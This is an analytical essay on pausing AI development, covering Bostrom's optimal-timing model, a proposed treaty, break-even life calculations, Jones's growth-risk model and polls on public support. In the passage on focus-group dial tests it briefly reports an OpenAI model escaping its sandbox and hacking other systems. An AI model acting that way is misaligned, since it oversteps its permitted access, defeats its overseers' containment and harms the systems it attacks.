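About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Supporters of a pause can reply that doctors and scientists would keep the AI they already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty that would leave existing models in use, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 computer operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues concede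 that this "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and nobody knows how many cures depend on larger models.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. That makes existing AI less likely to save many lives during a pause, but the pause could still do harm by delaying later cures. If a cure takes 15 years to reach patients whenever the research begins, starting the research ten years late means patients get the cure ten years late.

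### A rival moving ahead

The American Enterprise Institute has warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

Scher and colleagues want a halt but see limited value in a unilateral one. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead an agreement that covers every country.

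Critics reply that each government would still gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a game-theory model in which two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. In a simplified case, winning safely is worth 1 to a country and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the country is sure to win, racing has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C is above about 5.7. A government that considers a catastrophe six times as bad as victory is good would then rather have neither than race, even if it cares only about its own interests.

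In the full model, when governments fear a catastrophe less, the result depends on how close the countries are. If they are nearly level, both may race because each fears that the other will win. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. In some cases, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep to it.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", and a lead of about six months may be small enough to encourage a race. They argue that governments will come to fear a catastrophe more, citing expert statements and opinion polls, some from 2023. These are weak evidence of what the American or Chinese government would do. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

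### Faster catch-up after a pause

If a pause stops only large training runs, chips and algorithms will keep improving. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, developers could get 32 times as much from the same chips after a five-year pause, and they might use all of that improvement at once. Bostrom calls this build-up an "overhang". He thinks the resulting jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Wildavsky similarly argued that people learn from a technology by using it.

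A pause could avoid much of the overhang by covering chips and research as well as training runs. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms and track new chips. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. These rules would be harder to enforce than a limit on training runs, and they would stop some useful science.

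They would also address a weakness of any pause that caps training at a fixed number of computer operations. As algorithms improve, models trained just below the cap become more capable, so the pause gradually loses its effect.

There is little direct evidence about any of this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks or less, far too short to build up an overhang.

### Work moving to less careful developers

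A pause could also drive AI work underground or towards less scrupulous companies and governments. Bostrom adds that a pause that exempted national security might move the work from civilian laboratories to military ones, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses.

How much AI work would move abroad depends on the kind of pause. A leading developer can pause and use its lead for extra safety work, but only until a competitor catches up, so there is little reason for anyone to move. A national moratorium can last longer and gives companies more reason to leave. An international ban leaves them fewer places to go, but it needs powerful inspectors and might become permanent by default.

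The best reply is that frontier AI is hard to hide, because developers need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but could become less effective as AI advances. They list the risk of authoritarian abuse among its costs, but think that risk is greater without the treaty. No government has tried to enforce such a ban on AI, so these are predictions. Even if work moved elsewhere, the danger would increase only if the new developers were less careful than the old ones.

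### A break-even calculation

Some of these effects can be compared in expected lives. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year delay would cut this to 0.5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that 4.5-percentage-point reduction would save 0.045 × 8.2 billion, or about 370 million, expected lives.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. The delay leads to more deaths than it prevents only if AI would have prevented more than 370 million of those deaths, or roughly 60%. If the same reduction in risk took fifty years, about 3.1 billion people would die in that time, and the threshold would fall to about 12%.

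| Delay | Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved from catastrophe | Deaths during the delay | Share of those deaths AI must prevent for the delay to cost more lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% to 0.5% | 370 million | 620 million | 60% |
| 50 years | 5% to 0.5% | 370 million | 3.1 billion | 12% |
| 10 years | 5% to 4.9% | 8.2 million | 620 million | 1.3% |
| 10 years | 50% to 49.9% | 8.2 million | 620 million | 1.3% |
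| 10 years | 5% to 6% | −82 million | 620 million | None |

If the pause cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it causes more expected deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented at least 1.3% of deaths. This threshold is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. In the last row, the pause raises the risk, perhaps because development moves to less careful companies. It then causes 82 million expected deaths even if AI would have cured nobody.

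The benefit of a pause depends on how much it changes the risk. Scher and colleagues write that a 10% chance of extinction is "unacceptable", but that alone does not show that a pause would help. The level of risk does limit what a pause can achieve. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, even a perfect pause saves no more than 8.2 million expected lives. The most important figure for this calculation is how much a pause would reduce the risk, which the expert surveys did not estimate.

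Counting lives also ignores how long people would have lived. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that AI medicine would give each patient ten more years. The ten-year delay in the first row would then save about 15 billion years of life and lose at most 6.2 billion, so it would be worthwhile even if AI could have helped every patient. If AI could end ageing, a patient who died during the delay would lose centuries, and the 60% figure would again be roughly right.

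A shorter pause may be better than either a ten-year pause or none. If the risk falls from 5% to 0.5% over ten years by the same proportion each year, about 21%, the early years reduce it the most.

| Year of the delay | Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved from catastrophe | Deaths that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0% to 4.0% | 84 million | 62 million |
| Second | 4.0% to 3.2% | 67 million | 62 million |
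| Third | 3.2% to 2.5% | 53 million | 62 million |
| Tenth | 0.63% to 0.50% | 11 million | 62 million |

Even if AI would have prevented every death, the first two years of the delay save more lives than they lose, but the third does not. If AI would have prevented only a sixth of deaths, all ten years are worthwhile.

### Jones on growth and extinction

AI could also make people richer, which a count of deaths leaves out. The economist Charles Jones weighs higher incomes against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his basic model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

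v(c*) = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1%. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1% of 6 years' consumption, or 6%, so it is worth continuing. At a 2% risk the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how much a small difference in risk can matter.

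At the 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer, because extra money means less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, so society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

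A second model estimates what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In one version, AI also halves the death rate, which increases life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
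| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would not justify a risk much above 7%, because wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, so the case against a pause is much stronger if AI would save lives than if it would only make people richer.

These figures compare using AI with never using it, so they do not show that society should accept a 29% risk if waiting a few years could reduce it. Jones notes that a delay may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to pauses and includes a table of optimal pauses, but Houlden later found an error in the code. The corrected version, released in August 2025, shows a pause to be optimal in some cases where the original did not.

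### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as

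(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

A pause offers a third choice, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom finds the best delay, t*, with a formula that weighs falling AI risk against deaths from other causes:

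t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Annual reduction in AI risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
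|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the delay.

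The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now, which gives them an average of 40 more years. The real figure is lower, about 0.76% at 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today will die decades from now. In the ten-year example above, where the risk starts at 5% and falls by 21% a year, Bostrom's death rate gives no delay, while the real rate gives a delay of a little over two years, in line with the count of lives.

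The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year goes from zero to 29 years. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In that version, the best plan is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. The Sanders-Casar bill would do nearly the opposite by pausing development now.

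Bostrom writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people could be part of the right overall view, but is not the whole of it.

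Part of the moral problem is that the averages economists and philosophers use can obscure who dies. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who shares Parfit's concern for future generations would consider the chance of extinction worse.

### How much future generations count

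Jones includes future generations but usually gives them less weight the further in the future they live. If AI brings only wealth, giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, because extinction would prevent all of them from ever living.

If AI also halves the death rate, giving future generations more weight has the opposite effect. With γ at 2 and AI bringing unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. In this version the birth rate stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster indefinitely, and the model counts every additional life as a benefit. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

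Someone who cares about future generations has good reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer, because a few years' delay is tiny compared with how long humanity could survive. For that person, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, such as a war or an engineered disease that superintelligence might have prevented.

In the model from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), humanity should wait to deploy AGI until another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the risk of extinction from other causes that year. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

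Suppose the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it. In the ten-year example, the final year of delay still cuts the AI risk by 0.13 percentage points, so waiting the full ten years is worthwhile. Someone who counts only people alive today, and believes AI would end nearly all deaths, would launch it in the third year.

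## Whether support for a pause survives when its costs are stated

Almost any delay sounds attractive when a pollster mentions only the danger it would reduce. Since 2025, pollsters have asked several harder questions that include what people would have to give up, and majorities have usually still chosen caution.

A single question shows how many people accept a particular tradeoff, but not whether the downside changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers have to state the downside to one randomly chosen group and not to another. They have run a few similar experiments on opinion about AI, but these were about military competition and AI as a whole, not a pause.

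### Ten years, fifty years and a 1% risk

Researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about some of the hardest tradeoffs. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025, so the respondents answered before OpenAI's pauses and the incidents that led to them.

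As Noetel summarises it, the question stated how long people would wait and how much safer they would be, but not what they would lose by waiting. Respondents had to estimate that themselves, and someone who thinks of AI mainly as a chatbot would not expect to lose much. Support for the ten-year delay is still easy to defend, because on these figures AI would have to prevent about 60% of all deaths in that time for the delay to break even. For the fifty-year delay the threshold was only about 12%, so the majority's support for it is harder to defend.

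Neither delay brings the risk to zero. The 80% accepted a plan that leaves a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public insists on complete safety.

The answers to another question are harder to defend. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Suppose that a respondent has 40 years left to live and that the catastrophe would kill everyone immediately. Accepting the offer would raise the respondent's expected remaining life from 40 years to 59.4 (0.99 × 60), not counting the benefits of a stable climate. Refusing would give a longer expected life only if the risk were above one in three.

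One defence of refusing is that the benefits might never arrive. This doubt has to be extreme to justify refusing on its own, but much less doubt is needed if one also suspects that the true risk is above 1%.

| What the respondent believes | Expected years left after accepting (40 after refusing) |
|---|---|
| The offer is exactly as described | 59.4 |
| The risk is 1%, but the extra years have only a 2% chance of arriving | 40.0 |
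| The risk is really 10%, and the extra years have a 20% chance of arriving | 39.6 |

Survey respondents don't always accept the figures they are asked to assume. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many may have taken "a 1% risk" as a company's promise and doubted it.

Concern for future generations can also justify refusing, but only if people born later would get the extra 20 years of life anyway, for example from safer AI developed later. The gamble would then benefit only people alive today, by a total of about 160 billion years of life, while putting 1% of the entire future at stake. At 130 million births a year and 100 years per life, the future holds 100 times that many years of life if humanity lasts about another 1,200 years. Anyone who expects it to last longer, and who counts future lives equally, should refuse. If people born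 later would get the extra years only through the gamble, each of them would gain far more on average than they would lose from a 1% chance of never existing.

Another objection is that many people have not consented to the risk. A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on someone who has said no, and half of these respondents said no. Refusing also goes against some people's wishes, because it denies the extra years to those who wanted them. The two wrongs are equal only if killing people is no worse than failing to extend their lives, which many people would dispute.

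Noetel does not report why people refused, so we can't tell how many had any of this in mind. Their answers are the closest thing to a demand for zero risk in the polling on AI, but they don't prove one, because 1% is the smallest risk Noetel mentions. A very cautious person could refuse a 1% risk and still accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for the same reward.

At least 30% of respondents must have both supported the ten-year delay and refused the gamble (80% + 50% − 100%). They would accept the 0.5% risk that remained after a delay, but not a 1% risk in exchange for an enormous reward. Perhaps the highest risk they would accept lies between 0.5% and 1%. They may also have seen the first risk as already existing and the second as one they would create, like the Greensboro shoppers who used an insecticide every week but would not buy one that was slightly more dangerous.

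Noetel used the results to argue for stronger regulation in Australia. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to a movement that treats AI catastrophe as a priority, paid for an earlier round of the survey in 2024. After that round, one of the researchers said they did not know whether stating the trade-offs more clearly would have changed the answers. The 2025 questions made the trade-offs somewhat clearer. Other pollsters have also found Australians wary of AI, but did not ask about a delay. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, found that 64% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

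### As safe as flying

In the same Australian survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That standard is strict but not zero-risk. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and total deaths at about 150 a year.

Noetel also writes that expert forecasts imply AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. The comparison holds only for deaths per year. With about 330 people on each plane, five crashes a day would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150. The figure he gives first is the risk per flight, but nothing about AI corresponds to a single flight.

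Noetel does not show how he converted the forecasts into crashes, but the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament give almost the same answer. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to 31 million expected deaths. If the total chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the lowest forecast Noetel cites, the other 1.62% adds about 13 million expected deaths, assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity. Spread over 75 years, those 44 million deaths come to just under 600,000 a year.

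These figures are averages over possible futures, so Noetel's claim that Australians "currently face" the equivalent of five crashes a day is misleading. People die in plane crashes nearly every year, whereas on these forecasts by far the most likely death toll from an AI catastrophe is zero, with a small chance of hundreds of millions or more. The 4,000 figure also depends on the forecasts, so anyone who rejects them as guesswork will reject it too.

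Applied literally, the aviation standard would allow almost no risk of extinction. It allows 150 deaths a year, or 11,250 expected deaths over 75 years, which is equivalent to a 1-in-730,000 chance of everyone dying in that period. Nobody could currently show that an AI system met this limit.

Respondents probably did not mean this. At least 74% of them wanted aviation-level safety and also supported a delay that would leave a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. A 0.5% chance of extinction amounts to 41 million expected deaths, about 3,600 times the literal limit. Some may have seen the delay as only a first step. Others probably thought of aviation as an industry with inspectors, licences and crash investigations, and wanted the same for AI. The 94% is therefore better evidence that respondents wanted strict rules than that they had a particular level of acceptable risk in mind.

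### Falling behind China

In the United States, opponents of a pause often warn that China would take the lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% of US adults thought it was extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in AI, 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. By age, it was 56% among people 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

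When pollsters set American competitiveness in AI against safety, most voters choose safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from early April. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also chose stricter rules even though they would make American companies less competitive.

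Most of the 2025 respondents also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow down Chinese AI. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and staying ahead of China, and put safety first when they have to choose.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters chose caution, but the choice they faced was less direct. Each option was presented with its own advantage, either managing risks or staying ahead, and voters had to infer that being careful might mean falling behind. The sample was better than most because Fox's pollsters drew 1,001 people at random from a national voter file and reached most of them by phone, rather than relying on people who volunteer for online surveys. Majorities in every group favored caution, including men, Republicans and older voters, who were the most willing to race.

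All three questions were about regulation or speed. A voter who accepts some loss of competitiveness for safety rules has not agreed to stop work while a rival continues. Stopping would be a larger sacrifice, and majority support for regulation does not show whether people would accept it.

The warning about China also assumes that the United States has a lead to lose. Only 12% of Americans told Pew that their country was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level, and 33% were not sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead might dismiss the warning because the lead is already lost, or might think the country must not fall further behind. If more Americans believed their country was ahead, responses to the same question might be different.

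An older poll suggests that the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI can change some minds. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about AI policy before and after having them consider that threat. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. In the same poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, so many of them would presumably doubt that a joint pause could work.

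Two thirds still did not choose the fastest development, even after hearing one side of the argument. But a 14-point shift is large. If support for a pause fell by as much, the 67% that Verasight found in 2025 would drop to 53%. The effect might not carry over, though. It may also be inflated, because people asked a question twice with a warning in between can guess which way the pollster expects them to move. The project had no control group that answered twice without the warning.

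### An experiment on the arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) used control groups. All the American participants read that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some also read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

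Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), although the policies conflict. Stating a downside in the question was evidently not enough to make people treat the policies as a choice.

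Only the article with Musk's warning made a clear difference. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, and the people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The article about staying ahead of China and the one that quoted Hawking had little effect, even though the Hawking article also warned of war. Because only one of the three articles had a clear effect, the result may be partly due to chance or to Musk's reputation at the time.

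The experiment is now a historical baseline because it took place before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used a capable AI system. It was also about weapons, not a halt to development. Still, it suggests caution about the newer polls. If people can agree with two conflicting policies, a majority may support putting safety first even if China gains ground, while a majority also supports staying ahead of China even if safety suffers. Change Research avoided this problem in April 2026 by making voters choose between the two.

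### Asking for a threshold

In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used a different method to survey national security professionals, who know more than most people about competition with China. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and gave the probability at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. For 61%, the estimate was at least as high as that threshold. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050.

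The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, supported the survey. People worried about AI may also have been more eager to answer its 70 questions. Passing the threshold doesn't amount to support for a pause, because a respondent might prefer better safeguards.

The method would still suit a public poll because it would show directly whether someone's position depends on probability. A person who wants zero risk would give a threshold of zero, while someone who is cautious because the danger seems large would give a higher threshold and an even higher estimate of the risk. Pollsters could then see how many supporters of a pause would change their minds if they lowered their estimate.

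### Telling people about AI's benefits

The other main drawback of a pause is that it delays AI's benefits. The Axios poll described these only as "breakthroughs", and most people still preferred slow development. They might answer differently after reading about specific benefits they would be giving up, such as diagnoses or lessons.

In May 2024, researchers tested the effect of such details in an experiment within a large American survey. Their analysis covered 829 people randomly assigned to read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnoses, personalised teaching and safer streets, 877 assigned to read an article of similar length about the risks in the same areas, and 1,330 assigned to read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

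| Question | Change after reading about benefits | Change after reading about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The last statement is close to calling for a pause until safety is proven. Reading a page of good news about AI did not significantly weaken support for it, nor did it reduce the demand for regulation. People had taken the good news in, since it made them somewhat more favourable to AI. They apparently saw no contradiction between wanting the benefits and wanting scientists to be careful first.

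Participants may have seen no cost to caution because the article described what AI could do without saying that caution would delay it. To test whether stating that cost changes support for a pause, the researchers would have needed to add that patients might wait years longer for a better diagnosis.

The bad news affected support for AI nearly three times as much as the good news did. That fits the zero-risk reading, in which people attend more to dangers than to benefits. However, the two articles may not have been equally persuasive, and the risks participants read about were ordinary ones, such as pupils no longer learning to write.

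The experiment's groups were not strictly comparable, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The published text also gives the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

Short messages change opinion much less. In an earlier experiment that used a single sentence and a picture, 58% supported AI development without any message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one. Adding half a sentence about costs to a poll question would probably not change the results dramatically, unless it raised something people had not considered.

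### The optimist's script

People also have to believe in AI's benefits before they will count losing them as a cost. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests" in which groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to messages about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage. One script made the case for safety rules, and another the techno-optimist case against them.

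Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. They were also unimpressed by the idea of AI as a patient tutor for children and by the suggestion that it would solve its own demand for energy. If the wider public is as sceptical, most people will think they lose little from a pause, and pollsters who mention lost cures will not change many answers. Such scepticism would also help to explain why half of the Australians turned down 20 extra years of life.

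The contest favored the safety script, which Engagious was developing and rewrote between the two rounds after seeing what had failed. In July the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In August it described the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and hacked others in the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Similar work on the optimists' script might have produced a convincing example too, such as a patient whose disease AI had helped to treat.

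Engagious does not name a client or say how many people took part. Focus groups can help explain why an argument fails, but they are too small and unrepresentative to show how often it would fail. The safety script included proposals for testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", but not for a pause.

China was the one downside of a pause that troubled some participants without much prompting. Some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so their worry was a reason to include other countries in a pause, not necessarily to oppose one.

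### Supporters who see the costs

If supporters of a pause have overlooked its costs, the people who take those costs most seriously should support it least. The best evidence on this comes from Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026, the day OpenAI announced its first pause. In the survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, half of them strongly and half somewhat.

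Respondents also rated five possible downsides of a pause.

| Possible downside | All adults who call it a major problem | Daily AI users | Opponents of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US loses technological or military dominance | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| More competition from Chinese models | 33% | 46% | 54% |
| Job losses at AI companies and builders | 30% | 36% | 41% |
| A broader economic downturn | 26% | 40% | 37% |

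The fifth was the difficulty of getting AI companies in other countries to cooperate, which 35% of all adults called a major problem.

Opponents of a pause took its costs more seriously than the public as a whole. But people who used AI every day were also more likely than average to call each downside a major problem, and 78% of them supported a pause, compared with 72% of all adults. Since 45% of daily users saw losing dominance as a major problem, at least 23% of daily users both held that view and supported a pause (78% + 45% − 100%), so overlooking that cost does not explain their support.

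Just Capital did not report asking about the pause again after people had rated the downsides, so the survey cannot show whether thinking about them reduced support. The downsides listed did not include delayed medicines or other lost benefits. The pause question also stated an appealing purpose and covered slowing down as well as pausing. When asked what they most wanted addressed during a pause, 23% of supporters named no specific concern, which suggests that they had no particular plan in mind.

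The sample came from an online panel and was not random. Just Capital sells companies data on what the public expects of them, so it has an interest in the finding that a pause would increase trust. That interest gives it less reason to exaggerate how many people worry about the downsides.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a question about pausing AI either with or without its costs stated. Among the nearest substitutes, the experiments on the arms race and on news articles had control groups but did not ask about a pause. The Australian survey asked about a delay but stated its cost only in years, and Just Capital listed the costs but did not ask the question again afterward.

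The experiment would be cheap. Researchers could ask one group Verasight's question unchanged and add a sentence for each of three others. The second group would read about delayed medical treatments, and the third would read that China might overtake the United States. The fourth would read a sentence that mentioned no cost, in case a longer question changes answers by itself. About 370 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 67% to 57%. The total of 1,480 would be slightly fewer than the 1,509 in Verasight's original poll.

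Wording the costs would be harder than finding respondents. "China might overtake the United States" is a cost of an American pause but not of one that China joins, and Verasight did not specify who would pause. Respondents who imagine a worldwide agreement could reasonably ignore the warning, and the researchers would mistake them for people who do not care about the cost. The researchers would therefore have to name the countries that would pause. They would also have to state how much safer the pause would make people, as the Australian researchers did, because stating only the costs is as one-sided as omitting them.

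## Whether deliberation changes support for a pause

A poll question that mentions China or delayed cures gives people a few seconds to weigh a drawback of a pause, whereas a weekend of reading, discussion and questioning experts gives them much longer and lets them hear the replies to each argument. If most people who favour a pause have hardly thought about it, such a weekend should change many of their answers, in one direction or the other.

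Nobody appears to have tested whether deliberation changes support for pausing AI in a random sample of the public. The nearest evidence comes from deliberations on other AI policies and on giving up nuclear power.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin's Deliberative Poll is a method for finding out what people would think about an issue if they had good reason to study it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that his lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls. Most follow the same steps.

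1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public on a list of specific proposals.
2. They invite people from the sample to an event, usually for a fee, and send them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group with members from opposing sides checks the briefing first.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. A moderator tries to keep anyone from dominating.
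4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. In Norway in 2022, every group voted for two questions, and the experts answered the two that were most popular overall.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.

Participants in a deliberative poll answer privately and don't have to agree, whereas a random sample in a citizens' assembly usually works towards joint recommendations. Fishkin prefers private answers because a group that has to reach a verdict puts pressure on people who disagree.

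A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the event. Suppose that support for a pause fell from 67% to 57% among participants and from 67% to 63% in the control group. Participants' support would probably have fallen four points anyway, perhaps because of something in the news, so the event accounts for the other six. This comparison works best when researchers randomly assign people to attend, because those who choose to come may be more willing to change their minds.

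*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of discussion from that of the rest of a deliberative event, which can't be done with a control group alone. At a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, some groups first discussed expanding the local airport and others first discussed sharing tax revenue between towns, and everyone answered a survey before switching topics. Discussion changed opinions on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, but had little effect on opinions about the airport, a familiar local dispute. A pause on AI is probably between the two in familiarity, since it has been in the news for months but few voters have had to think about who would enforce it.

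### Objections to the method

Whoever writes the briefing decides which arguments people read first. Fishkin addresses this by having opposing sides approve the text and letting participants raise anything it leaves out. That works well if the two sides accept roughly the same facts. But a briefing on a pause would have to cover the chance of catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely. Even if it included both a high and a low estimate, readers might give more weight to the higher one, as people did in Viscusi's study. Leaving the estimates out would make it hard for participants to weigh a pause.

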